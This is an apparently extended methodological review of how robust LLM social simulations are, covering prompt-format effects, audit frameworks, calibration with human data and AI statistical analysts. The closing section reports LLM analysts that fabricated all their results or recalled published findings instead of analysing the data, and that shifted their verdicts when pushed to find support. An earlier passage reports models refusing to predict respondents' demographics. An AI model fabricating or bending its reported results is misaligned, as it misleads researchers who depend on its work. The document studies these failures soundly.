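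Cummins used 500 respondents and eleven items to test 66 configurations, which combined eleven model settings, three prompt styles and two amounts of background information. Thirteen produced too little usable output because some LLMs refused to predict a person's gender, age or race. The other 53 scored from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. Without the three sensitive items, all 66 could be scored, and the scores ranged more widely, from 0.01 to 0.86.

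Some of these scores are based on very few complete cases, in one instance only six. But scores still ranged from 0.23 to 0.78 among configurations with at least 100 complete cases, so small samples explain only a little of the variation.

The top score came from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5 with full background information and a prompt written as a narrative. In the two-scale study, GPT-3.5 with the same temperature and amount of information had done worse than about three quarters of configurations at recovering the correlation. A configuration's success in one paper is therefore weak evidence that it will work in another study. Newer models did not do better than older ones, although the newest in the comparison were small versions of GPT-5.

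### One persona in three formats

Cummins's simulated respondents did not interact. When participants do interact, a change in one participant's answer also changes what the others respond to. Ye and colleagues, who match the robustness evidence a study needs to the level of claim it makes, tested this case with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

In each of ten rounds, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting always earns more points within a single round, but two players who defect throughout finish with 10 points each instead of the 30 they would get by cooperating throughout.

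Ye and colleagues had two copies of the same LLM play each other. They gave both copies the persona of a strategic player who maximises long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit and stays competitive, and wrote that persona as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a small table. Each condition had 30 runs, and each run counted as one observation.

Ye and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower with the list than with the paragraph. They used Mann–Whitney tests, which compare the ranks of the runs without assuming a bell curve, and did not correct for multiple tests. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) then reported a stricter analysis in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, which paired runs by seed and made that correction. Cooperation fell from 98.2% to 23.0%, a drop of 75.2 points (95% interval 62.0 to 88.3). The table gives the change from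 the paragraph format in each of the four models.

| Model | Change with the list, in points | Change with the table, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 (not significant) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

A team that had tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that the format hardly matters. Which format differs from the rest also depends on the model. It is the list for GPT-5.2 and the paragraph for Gemini.

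The three texts are not perfectly equivalent. In the paragraph, "competitive" comes at the end of a longer sentence, while the list has a separate line, "Stay strategic and competitive". This difference can't fully explain GPT-5.2's results, because the table contains the same line and cooperation under the table format was about 97%. An auditor would also want the number of unreadable replies for each format, since the program retries once after an unreadable reply and then records a defection.

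Interaction can magnify or hide a format effect. Ye and colleagues also had the LLMs play against four simple programs: one always cooperates, one always defects, one chooses at random and one copies its opponent's last move. Switching from paragraph to list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average against these programs, and by about three times as much when two copies of the model played each other. Switching from paragraph to table changed cooperation by 59 points against the programs but by only 1 point between two copies. Testing one participant in isolation is therefore a poor guide to how a whole simulation will react.

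Other changes had smaller effects. Describing the choices in moral terms, as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person, raised GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 19.3 points. The rate under the standard wording must therefore have been below 81%, even though the same paragraph persona had produced 98.2% in the persona experiment. The most likely reason is that the two experiments described the game in different words. Changing how the prompt displayed past rounds changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by at most 6.2 points.

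### Settings in a simulated social network

The other test case was an echo chamber, a network in which people mostly interact with those who agree with them. Over 15 rounds, 100 participants, each with a view on regulating AI, could post, repost, reply or stay silent. They saw only their neighbours' posts. Their views were fixed, so the simulation measures who interacts with whom, not whether opinions polarise. The main measure is 0 when people interact across groups as often as chance would predict, and 1 when they interact only within their own group.

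With GPT-5.2, the starting network affected the results. As Ye and colleagues slightly increased the clustering of like-minded neighbours, the measure rose from 0.142 to 0.247 and then to 0.287. Most interaction stayed within groups in every version, but how much depended on which group held the best-connected positions.

The two papers differ on the remaining settings. In the earlier one, showing ten posts instead of five raised the measure by 0.030, while participants' probability of being active in a round made no significant difference. In the later one, the longer feed raised the measure by only 0.001, and the probability of being active had a clear effect of 0.068. The stricter tests don't explain these differences, since they affect an estimate's significance and not its size. Random variation could explain the change in the feed result. Whatever the cause, it would be risky to copy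 a list of "settings that matter" from an earlier study, even one by the same team with the same model.

The format of the profiles mattered more than any of these settings. When GPT-5.2 received them as prose instead of bullets, the measure fell by 0.194. Participants chose the same type of action 99.7% of the time, but picked the same person to reply to or repost only 55.1% of the time. Checking how often participants post or reply would not have revealed the change.

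Some simulations seem to tolerate small changes. *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents* (Williams and Hosseinichimeh, 2026) reports runs from about 2023 in which ChatGPT decided each day whether 100 townspeople would stay at home during an epidemic. Replacing "knows about" the virus with "is aware of" made no detectable difference, and neither did changing people's names, but replacing "knows" with "learns" kept more people at home. Each condition had only five runs, so the null results may reflect the small sample. The regressions also count every simulated day as a separate observation, which makes the positive findings look more certain than they are.

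### What an auditor can vary

Ye and colleagues' Taxonomy for Robustness Audits in LLM Simulations (TRAILS) lists what to vary. Eight of its dimensions concern the simulation's design, and five concern how the prompt presents that design to the LLM. The examples here apply TRAILS to the study of popularity ranking and political camps.

| Group | Dimension | Example for the feed study |
|---|---|---|
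| Design: individual | Model and its settings | A model from another developer |
| | Profiles | Profiles from survey data instead of invented ones |
| | Beliefs and reasoning | Participants reflect before updating an opinion, or don't |
| | Memory | The last two rounds or the last four |
| Design: interaction | Rules of interaction | How often each user is active |
| | Intervention | Ranking starts at once or halfway through |
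| Design: system | Environment | How clustered the network is |
| | Population | 100 users or 1,000; more or fewer moderates |
| Presentation | Format | Profile as prose, list or table |
| | Order and place of instructions | Rules before or after the profile |
| | Wording | Users called "Agent A" or "Alice" |
| | Display of history | Past posts as a transcript or as structured data |
| | Sequence | Who posts first |

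TRAILS excludes measurement by design, so an auditor has to add alternative measures. In a study of polarisation, the choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. In Bin Tareaf's simulations, the variance of opinions and their distance from neutral supported opposite conclusions.

The two halves of TRAILS don't fully separate real social conditions, which limit a finding's scope, from implementation details, which should not affect it. Ye and colleagues treat the moral wording of the game as a real condition, although it belongs to presentation, because people also respond to how a choice is described. They treat feed length as an implementation detail in their echo-chamber study, but in a study of platform design it would be a real feature of the product. Some wordings presented as equivalent also differ in meaning. TRAILS lists "left" and "Democrat" as alternatives, though many Americans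 on the left would not call themselves Democrats. The auditor therefore has to classify each change for the particular claim and record the reason.

### The Audit Card, filled in

Ye and colleagues' Social Simulation Audit Card turns this into five steps. The version below applies the card to GPT-5.2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, using their results. They did not set a tolerance, so the ten-point one is invented.

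| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperate at a stable rate over ten rounds. The claim is exploratory and concerns only the simulation. |
| 2. Classify the changes | Persona format and display of past rounds: no real-world counterpart. Wording of the game: a real condition. |
| 3. Register the tests and the criterion | Three persona formats, three wordings and four displays, with 30 runs each. The claim survives if cooperation changes by no more than 10 points. |
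| 4. Report the sensitivity | Largest changes: 75.2 points for persona format, 19.3 for wording and 6.2 for the display of past rounds. |
| 5. Set the scope | Implementation-sensitive. |

The card allows four outcomes. A claim is *robust* if it holds under every change tested and the tests were broad and precise enough. It is *scope-limited* if it holds only under some of the real conditions, which would have been the result here if nothing but the wording of the game had mattered. It is *implementation-sensitive* if the conclusion changes substantially because of a choice that should not matter. It is *inconclusive* if the tests were too few or too imprecise to tell.

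The 6.2-point change is statistically significant, but the claim still holds under a ten-point tolerance and would fail under a five-point one. The outcome also applies to only one model. In DeepSeek, every estimated change was below ten points, so the same claim might well count as robust there.

Two papers by Ye and colleagues show why a verdict on echo chambers needs a fixed criterion. The earlier paper treats an echo chamber as present when more than half of interactions stay within a group. Only 46% did in the least clustered network, so the claim was limited in scope. The later paper reports how much the measures changed but sets no threshold for an echo chamber, and its verdict is inconclusive.

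### Is the extra work worth it?

Every method is sensitive to arbitrary choices, as sceptics of such audits can point out. Survey answers shift with the wording of a question, and the results of older agent-based models depend on their starting values. Ye and colleagues agree, but reply that those fields developed routines for dealing with the problem, such as reporting results under many alternative analyses. The kinds of sensitivity also differ, because how people respond to the wording of a question is a fact about people that a survey researcher may want to know, whereas social scientists usually have no interest in how an LLM responds to bullet points in a prompt.

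A more serious objection is that no laboratory can afford to test every dimension on every model. Ye and colleagues answer that modest claims need only modest audits, and that researchers can concentrate on the choices most likely to affect the claim but should list what they left untested. Their experiment shows that a useful test can be inexpensive. A ten-round game with two players takes 20 LLM calls, so comparing two persona formats over 30 runs each takes 2 × 30 × 20 = 1,200 calls, excluding retries. That was enough to reveal a 75-point difference. A simulation with thousands of participants costs far more, but its designers can often run a smaller version first.

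Cummins asks whether researchers might do better to spend their effort on collecting human data if a silicon sample needs this much development and some human data to check it. That seems right for an ordinary survey of people who are easy to reach, but it is less persuasive for a simulated society, which may have no affordable human equivalent.

Any small set of tests is also somewhat arbitrary. Vaccaro suggests registering the entire set in advance, along with the rule for combining the results, and then reporting every result. The rule might be a pooled average, the worst case, or a specification curve, which plots every estimate in order of size. If a claim is supposed to hold under every change, the worst case is the natural choice, because an average can hide a configuration in which the effect disappears.

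### Choosing a few tests and counting the runs

Ye and colleagues say tests should target choices that could explain the claimed result in another way, cover a meaningful range of alternatives, and include several model families if the claim is about LLMs in general.

The feed study estimates a difference between two feeds, so only that difference has to stay stable. A new profile format that moves the camps apart equally under both feeds doesn't change it. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) likewise tests whether the estimated effect of an intervention is stable across models and wordings, because seeing a pattern isn't enough to identify what produced it.

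For the feed study, a reasonable short list of changes is two alternative profile formats, one rewording of the instructions, one other way of displaying past posts, and two other levels of network clustering. The researcher makes these six changes one at a time, each time starting from the registered configuration. The baseline takes 3 models × 2 feeds × 30 runs = 180 runs. Testing each change with 10 runs per model and feed adds 6 × 3 × 2 × 10 = 360 runs.

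The last column of the next table is based on a cost of about $2 per run, which Williams and Hosseinichimeh give for 100 participants over 50 time steps in June 2023. Prices and prompt lengths differ, so the comparison between rows matters more than the dollar amounts.

| Plan | Configurations per model | Runs | Cost at $2 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline only | 1 | 180 | $360 |
| Baseline plus six changes, ten runs each | 7 | 540 | $1,080 |
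| The same, 30 runs each | 7 | 1,260 | $2,520 |
| Every combination, 30 runs each | 36 | 6,480 | $12,960 |

Whether ten runs are enough depends on how much their results vary. The 95% interval around the difference between two feeds extends about 1.96 × *s* × √(2/*n*) on either side, where *s* is the standard deviation between runs and *n* is the number of runs per feed. If a pilot gives *s* = 0.2 points, the margin is about 0.18 with ten runs and 0.10 with 30. The plan for the feed study requires the whole interval to lie above 0.2 points. An estimated effect of 0.4 would meet this requirement with ten runs, while an effect of 0.32 would meet it with 30 but not with ten. The researcher can register a rule that any change with an unclear result at ten runs gets 20 more runs.

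Using the same seeds for both feeds can narrow the interval, because the two sides then share some of the same random events. One simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* used ten paired seeds on its main model and three on each of two others. Because there were so few runs, the paper relies on event counts within runs and differences between matched runs, and doesn't report tight intervals for averages across runs.

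Changing one thing at a time misses choices that matter only in combination. To look for these without running all 36 combinations, the researcher can add a few drawn at random. Five combinations, with ten runs per feed in each of the three models, add 5 × 3 × 2 × 10 = 300 runs, for a total of 840. If the effect disappears in one of them, the researcher can undo its changes one by one to find which ones are responsible.

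## Correcting simulated estimates with human data

A simulated result can stay the same through every change of model, prompt and profile format and still be wrong about people. With even a modest number of human answers to the same question, a researcher can measure how wrong the estimate is and correct it.

### Why agreement on past studies is not enough

Hullman and colleagues argue against skipping the human sample, even when an LLM has a good record. They base their argument on work by Ludwig and colleagues, who set out two conditions under which LLM answers could safely replace human ones.

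One condition is that the LLM was not trained on any of the studies in the class the researcher wants to generalise to. Developers of the largest commercial models typically don't publish their training data, so researchers who use these models have to stick to settings that postdate the training cut-off.

The other condition is that the LLM's errors are unrelated to whatever the analysis compares. Suppose Democrats and Republicans both give $50 to a charity on average, and an LLM predicts $52 for Democrats and $48 for Republicans. Its average error is zero and each prediction is off by only $2, but the simulation shows a $4 partisan gap that doesn't exist. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which LLM labels were 90% accurate. A regression on those labels was still biased by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about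 40% of the time.

A researcher could confirm the second condition only by knowing how people would answer the new question, which would make the simulation unnecessary. A good record is still a reason to expect a reasonable answer, but it doesn't provide the kind of guarantee that a random sample of people does.

### More simulated participants don't remove the bias

Suppose average support for a policy is 4.0 on a seven-point scale, and an LLM's answers average 4.4 with a standard deviation of 1. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 ÷ √*N* on either side of 4.4, where *N* is the number of simulated participants.

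| Simulated participants | Reported 95% interval | Contains the true 4.0? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.96 to 4.84 | Yes |
| 100 | 4.20 to 4.60 | No |
| 10,000 | 4.38 to 4.42 | No |

The interval narrows around the LLM's average answer, which stays 0.4 away from people's average answer. The interval's width shows only how precisely the researcher has measured the LLM's average.

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, convert this fixed error into an equivalent number of people by dividing the variance of human answers by the simulation's mean squared error. If human answers in the example have a standard deviation of 2, the result is 2² ÷ 0.4² = 25, so the 10,000 simulated participants are about as accurate as 25 randomly chosen people.

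Bang and colleagues asked sixteen LLMs to estimate what share of a population would choose each answer to a survey question. On 961 questions from older surveys, the models' estimates were as accurate as surveying between 6 and 23 people, depending on the model. On 250 questions from polls taken after the models' training, the range was 7 to 49 people. Combining all sixteen models raised this to only 25 people on the older questions, because the models share most of their errors. These figures are averages over many questions, and the worst tenth of questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error.

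### The correction in its simplest form

Statistical calibration measures the LLM's error on real people and removes it. The best-known version is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, adapted it to studies that combine human participants with LLM predictions. To estimate an average, a researcher takes four steps:

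1. Draw *n* people from the target population and record their answers.
2. Give the LLM the profile of each of these people, without the answer, and record its prediction.
3. Give the LLM the profiles of *N* other members of the same population and record those predictions too.
4. Combine the three averages:

corrected estimate = human mean + *λ* × (mean prediction for the large sample − mean prediction for the human sample)

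The weight *λ* (lambda) sets how much the predictions count. At 0 the estimate is the human mean, and at 1 the predictions count in full.

Suppose 200 people give an average answer of 4.1. The LLM's predictions for the same 200 people average 4.6, and its predictions for 10,000 others average 4.5. With *λ* = 0.5, the corrected estimate is 4.1 + 0.5 × (4.5 − 4.6) = 4.05. The correction lowers the estimate because the LLM predicts slightly more support among the 200 than among the 10,000 others, which suggests that the human sample happened to include a few too many supporters.

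The LLM in this example overestimates support by about half a point, but that error appears in both of its averages and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If the LLM were another two points too high for everybody, the averages would be 6.6 and 6.5, and the estimate would still be 4.05. More complicated errors also cancel, such as when an LLM exaggerates young people's support, because it does so in both samples and the share of young people in each differs only by chance.

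Calibration also makes the choice of configuration matter much less. Two prompts fixed in advance may give very different raw answers, but after correction both give estimates of the human average that differ only by chance.

### How much precision it adds

Three more symbols are needed to choose *λ*. The standard deviation of the human answers is *σ*, that of the predictions is *s*, and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between people's answers and the LLM's predictions for them. The variance of the corrected estimate is

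*σ*²/*n* − 2*λρσs*/*n* + *λ*²*s*²(1/*n* + 1/*N*)

The first term is the variance of the human mean alone. The second is the benefit of predictions that go up and down with the answers, and the third is the noise that the predictions bring with them. The sum is smallest when

*λ* = *ρ* × (*σ*/*s*) × *N*/(*N* + *n*)

Putting this value back into the variance gives

*σ*²/*n* × (1 − *ρ*² × *N*/(*N* + *n*))

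With *n* = 200, *N* = 10,000 and *ρ* = 0.5, the factor in brackets is 1 − 0.25 × 0.980 = 0.755. The corrected estimate is therefore as precise as a plain average of 265 people (200 ÷ 0.755). With *ρ* = 0.2, the factor is 0.961 and the equivalent sample is only 208 people. The next table shows how these results change with the size of the simulated sample.

| Correlation *ρ* | *N* = 200 | *N* = 2,000 | *N* = 10,000 | Unlimited *N* |
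|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 204 people | 208 | 208 | 208 |
| 0.5 | 229 | 259 | 265 | 267 |
| 0.8 | 294 | 478 | 537 | 556 |

The correlation matters far more than the number of simulated participants. Peng and colleagues' digital twins had a correlation of 0.197, which puts them in the top row. If *σ* is 2, the margin of error for 200 people is ±0.277 without predictions like theirs and ±0.272 with them.

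Setting *λ* to 1 can make the estimate worse. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) shows that when predictions vary as much as human answers do, this setting helps only if the correlation between the two is above 0.5. At *ρ* = 0.2, with 10,000 simulated participants, it would make the estimate from the 200 people only as precise as one from 123 people without simulation. An auditor should therefore check that the study estimated *λ* rather than assuming its value.

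### Correcting a treatment effect

For an experiment, the researcher corrects each group's average and then takes the difference. In an invented example, 100 people see a persuasive message and 100 don't.

| | With the message | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Human mean | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Mean prediction for the same people | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| Mean prediction for 10,000 other profiles | 5.2 | 4.4 |

The human data give an effect of 0.5, while the simulation alone gives 5.2 − 4.4 = 0.8. With *λ* = 0.5 in both groups, the corrected effect is

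0.5 + 0.5 × [(5.2 − 5.3) − (4.4 − 4.4)] = 0.45

The exaggerated 0.8 doesn't pull the result upwards. For the same reason, an LLM that forecast the average effect perfectly but gave everyone in a group the same answer would contribute nothing, because both brackets would be zero. An LLM improves a calibrated estimate by predicting which people within a group answer high or low. GPT-4's correlation of 0.85 with the treatment effects in Hewitt and colleagues' archive is therefore weak evidence of how much it would save in a calibrated experiment.

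van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, derive a family of such estimators and show that they remain unbiased even in small samples under stated design conditions. Some use predictions of how each person would respond both with and without the treatment. Ruan, Ma and colleagues (2025) developed a related method, CALM, and proved that its estimates converge on the true effect even when the predictions are biased.

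Arbour and colleagues argue that a randomised experiment needs no new method, because the researcher can add the LLM's prediction to an ordinary regression of the outcome on the treatment, as one would add age or an earlier test score. The regression estimates how much weight to give the predictions, and that weight shrinks towards zero if they are useless. This approach also needs no outside pool of profiles, because random assignment makes each group comparable to the whole experiment.

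They tested this on two experiments with 600 people each, which compared opt-in with opt-out choices. GPT-5.4 simulated a digital twin of each participant. One analysis used the twin's answer for whichever version the participant had not seen.

| Estimated effect of the treatment | Organ donation | Green energy |
|---|---|---|
| People only | +4.4 points | +24.7 points |
| Twins fill in the missing answers, no correction | −27.8 | −19.6 |
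| Regression with the twins' predictions | +4.4 | +24.7 |
| Change in variance with regression | −2.1% | −13.7% |
| Change in variance with full correction (*λ* = 1) | +36.3% | +8.0% |

Without correction, the twins' estimates of both effects had the opposite sign from the human estimates. The human estimate for organ donation is uncertain, with a standard error of 4.0 points, but the twins' estimate of −27.8 is far outside its margin of error. The regression correction was safe but hardly helped with organ donation, where the twins' correlation with people was only about 0.13.

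### What the correction assumes

Both sets of profiles must come from the population that the claim is about. Suppose the large sample contains too many graduates, and this raises the LLM's average prediction by 0.3. With *λ* = 0.5, the estimate is 0.15 too high, and adding more simulated participants won't correct it. YuLan-OneSim's default profiles would not meet this requirement because they describe no actual population. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) took their large sample from the American Community Survey, which has more than three million real records a year, and weighted it to match the surveys they wanted to improve.

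The human sample must also represent the population. If all 200 people are psychology students, calibration gives a more precise estimate only for psychology students. Wei and Zhu stress that the method alone does not fix the bias from missing people who refuse to take part or whom the survey cannot reach. Hullman and colleagues describe an extension by Guerdan and colleagues that reweights an unrepresentative sample, but it needs a correct model of either how participants were selected or how they answer.

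The LLM's predictions for both samples also have to come from the same model version, prompt and type of profile. If the 200 people have long interview transcripts and the 10,000 others have only demographic facts, the LLM's errors may differ between the samples and so not cancel.

Finally, the correction requires that researchers not tune the predictions on the same answers they use to correct them. Suppose an LLM overestimates support by half a point, and a researcher rewrites the prompt until its predictions match the 200 people exactly. If they match only by chance, the LLM may still be half a point too high for everyone else. The correction is then zero, and with *λ* = 1 the final estimate is half a point too high. The same problem arises if the researcher fine-tunes the LLM on these answers or uses them to pick the best of many configurations. Researchers can avoid it by using one part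 of the human data for tuning and another for correction. Estimating *λ* from the same answers causes a milder version of the problem, so researchers estimate it on one half of the data, apply it to the other, and then swap the halves.

An analyst who meets all these conditions must still choose an estimator. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) runs seven estimators on one artificial dataset with a true effect of 0.3. The estimates range from 0.15 to 0.50. All seven intervals contain the true value, but only some exclude zero. The preregistered plan should therefore name the estimator as well as the LLM and prompt.

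The guarantee also applies only to the quantity the researcher corrected. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) applied a correction for the whole population to estimates for seven subgroups in a diet survey. The error fell in six of them but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% among women. A claim about women needs a correction based on data from enough women.

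### Where calibration cannot reach

Some of the most attractive uses of simulated participants are studies of groups with no available human sample, such as elites or people in the past. Without answers from the target population, researchers cannot estimate the LLM's error.Borrowing a correction from another group assumes that the LLM makes the same errors about both groups. That may be true, but it is the same assumption about generalisation that calibration is supposed to avoid.

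Corrections to predictions of future events can go out of date. A researcher can use what people say today to calibrate an LLM's predictions of how they will vote, but opinions may change before election day. Over a short interval, earlier human data are often better than a simulation. Bang and colleagues looked at 44 poll questions that pollsters repeated within five weeks. The earlier result was as informative as a sample of 286 respondents, whereas LLMs without access to it were only as informative as 18 to 86 respondents.

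Simulated societies pose a different problem because the formulas assume independent observations. In the feed study, 100 users who read each other's posts influence each other, so each network provides only one observation of how far the camps drift apart. Calibrating that outcome would require several separate networks of real people under each feed, each with a simulated counterpart. With a correlation of 0.5, ten human networks would give about the same precision as 13 without simulation. Even that figure would be doubtful, since ten observations are too few to estimate the correlation or *λ* well. Wei and Zhu warn that corrections become unstable and confidence intervals unreliable when there are very few independent units.

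Calibrating one component, such as how far a single post moves a reader's opinion, would improve the simulation's inputs, but the statistical guarantee would not cover the polarisation that emerges after 30 rounds.

### Measured savings

Researchers have tried calibration on a fair range of human data, with mostly small gains. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska's team combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 LLM predictions. This raised the effective sample size by at most about 13%, to 11,275. By the formula for estimating an average, that gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between the predictions and the human decisions.

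Krsteski and colleagues worked with much smaller human samples. They used one question about diet and two about economic and political opinions, with 100 human answers for each. Without correction, four ways of generating answers with LLMs missed the true averages by 35% to 86%. Correction with an estimated *λ* reduced these errors to between 3% and 5%. Most of this improvement must come from the human answers, because *λ* averaged between 0.05 and 0.3, which leaves the estimate close to the plain human mean. The effective sample size is a better measure of what the LLM added, and it grew by 1% to 14% with the estimated *λ* but shrank in every case when *λ* was fixed at 1.

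The team also tested ways to divide 1,000 human answers between fine-tuning and correction. The error was lowest with 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. Using more for fine-tuning made the estimates more precise on average, but it also made them more biased and the gain less certain.

Wei and Zhu applied the method to 83 questions about opinions and health from two large American surveys. The best LLM predictions raised the effective sample size by less than 3% on average, while conventional machine-learning models trained on human answers raised it by about 7% to 12%. The LLMs were small, including GPT-5 mini, and were given only demographic and economic facts. LLMs may be more useful for new questions that have no earlier answers to train on. GPT-5 mini predicted people's ratings of their own health about as well as a conventional model trained on 1,000 answers.

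The most impressive gain comes from *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2026), which reanalysed an experiment on whether free access increases citations to scientific papers. GPT-4o mini read pairs of abstracts and judged, for example, which paper would receive more citations. In the best case, using these judgments improved precision as much as adding nearly 50% more papers to the experiment would have. However, the papers date from 2007, so the LLM may have learned during training which ones became well known, and a new study might gain less.

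| Study | Human data | Gain in effective sample size from LLM predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Broska and colleagues | 10,000 moral decisions | Up to 13% |
| Krsteski and colleagues | 100 answers per question | 1% to 14% |
| Wei and Zhu | Two national surveys | Under 3% on average |
| Arbour and colleagues, twin experiments | 600 people each | 2% and 16% |
| Lowe and colleagues, citations | 1,248 papers in five journals | Up to nearly 50% |

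Better LLMs should raise these figures, but people are hard to predict by any method. Hullman and colleagues point out that people often answer the same question differently on two occasions. Wei and Zhu describe a competition in which 160 teams used thousands of facts about families to predict children's lives at age 15. The best model explained about 23% of the variation in the most predictable outcome. With predictions of that quality, a sample of 200 people would give estimates about as precise as a sample of 260 would without them.

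### Comparing the cost with recruiting more people

van Loon and Kanopka's software guide prices a human response at $5 and a prediction at one cent. With a budget of $5,000, their program recommends 970 people and two predictions for each of 7,500 other profiles. The standard error falls from 0.0595 with 1,000 people and no predictions to 0.0431, which is what about 1,900 people would give. The artificial predictions in this example have correlations of roughly 0.64 and 0.77 with the outcomes, though, and real LLMs have rarely come close to that.

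The case for buying predictions is weaker in the earlier example with 200 people. At the same prices, predictions for 10,200 profiles cost $102. If the correlation is 0.5, they add the equivalent of 65 people, who would cost $325. If it is 0.2, they add the equivalent of about eight people, worth $41, so the researcher would do better to spend the $102 on 20 more participants. A pool of 2,000 profiles costs only $22 and is worth about $38 even at the lower correlation, but few researchers would run a more complicated study to save $16. One cent per prediction is also probably too little for the most detailed profiles, since each prompt in Arbour and colleagues' twin experiments contained about 127,000 characters.

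The comparison should include other easily obtained information about the participants. In an online search experiment with 5,000 users, Arbour and colleagues found that an LLM's predictions reduced the variance by 1.3%. Users' past behaviour reduced it by 15.5%, and combining the two reduced it by 16.4%.

Bang and colleagues propose a different way to reduce the number of interviews needed, by counting the LLM's estimate as a fixed number of extra respondents. In tests on surveys that had not been used to set the weights, 100 people plus simulations gave estimates about as accurate as those from 123 people. This method uses the LLM's skill at predicting averages, which calibration discards, but it brings the bias back into each individual estimate. If the LLM counts as 23 people and is off by 20 percentage points, the combined figure is off by 23/123 × 20 = 3.7 points, apart from sampling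 error. That may be acceptable for a survey with hundreds of routine questions, where average accuracy matters most, but calibration is safer for testing a single hypothesis about people.

Whichever method researchers choose, they have to decide which questions to ask people. Bang and colleagues compared two designs with a budget of 50 interviews per question. Asking 50 people every question and adding the best LLM's estimates was equivalent to having 81 respondents. Asking 100 people half the questions, and having the LLM use their answers to predict the rest, was equivalent to having 72.

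## Checking the statistical analysis and the verdict

After collecting the responses, with or without a correction from human data, an automated social researcher has an LLM analyse them. The LLM chooses an analysis, which produces an estimate, and then states the estimate in words as a verdict. An auditor should check the analysis, the estimate and the verdict separately, because any one of them can be wrong when the other two are fine. Most of the evidence on how well AI agents do this work comes from real data, so an auditor also has to judge which findings apply to simulations.

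A verdict can be wrong even when the statistics behind it are correct, as the invented plan for the feed study shows. Suppose every model gives an estimate of 0.15 with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.25. The interval excludes zero (p = 0.003), so an LLM could truthfully write that popularity ranking significantly increased the distance between the camps. Most readers would take that as support. But the interval includes values both above and below the plan's minimum effect of 0.2 points, so the verdict under the registered rule is "undecided". McShane, Gal and Duhachek use the term "dichotomania" for errors that come from sorting results into "significant" and "not significant", and describe them as particularly common among human researchers.

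### What carries over from real data

Findings about verdicts should carry over well to simulated studies, because putting an estimate into words is the same task whether the numbers came from people or from LLMs. Findings about the choice of analysis carry over less directly. Much of the disagreement among analysts of real surveys is about which background variables to control for and which respondents to drop. A simulated experiment removes some of these decisions because it assigns participants at random and can have complete data.

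Other features of simulations give the analyst more freedom. The system can generate more data at any point, and the LLM that picks the test may also have proposed the hypothesis, written the participants' prompts and, as in S-Researcher, seen a summary of the output. The percentages below are therefore poor forecasts for any particular simulation, but the analyses behind them failed in ways that are all possible in a simulation.

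### Nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave LLM analysts a dataset, a hypothesis and an exact estimand, and left the rest of the analysis to them. One task was to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Of 29 human teams that had already analysed the same data, 20 found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Another task used a randomised experiment on whether AI assistance makes programmers slower. The last used American election surveys to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy positions that fit their ideology more closely.

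Four LLMs did the analyses under five framings. The prompt was neutral, described the hypothesis as implausible, described it as plausible, or pushed the analyst moderately or strongly to find support for it. Each analyst had to report an estimate, a p-value and whether the data supported the hypothesis.

Across 4,946 runs, the framing had a large effect on the verdicts. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between the most sceptical framing and the strongest push for support by 34 percentage points on the television question and by 66 on the programming experiment. Random assignment evidently doesn't prevent this. Most of the shift came from the prompts that asked for support, while calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference.

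Bertran and colleagues had another LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.5, audit every run. It received the final report and the full transcript, including the code, tool calls and intermediate output, so it could check whether the reported numbers came from the analysis. It needed to check this because some analysts in pilot runs had invented all their results, and others had recalled the published findings without analysing the data. The auditor scored each run from 0 to 10 on about a dozen criteria and gave an overall verdict. One criterion was whether the analysis estimated the right quantity (0 for the wrong quantity, 5 for a partial match, 10 for a precise match). Others covered the handling of clustered data, the robustness checks, and whether the analyst's verdict followed from the size and uncertainty of the estimate.

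The auditor passed 3,303 runs, or 67%. The next table shows how often it rejected each LLM's work.

| LLM doing the analysis | Rejected under the neutral framing | Rejected under the strongest push for support |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 32% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19% | 57% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 29% | 84% |
| All four | 23% | 57% |

Sonnet was both an analyst and the auditor, so its low rejection rate under the neutral framing could reflect leniency towards its own work as well as better analysis. It still rejected almost half of its own runs under the strongest push, so it could detect some faults in its own work. The study did not include a human check of the auditor's decisions, and Bertran and colleagues say that how to evaluate such auditors is an open question. Tests with planted errors can help to answer it.

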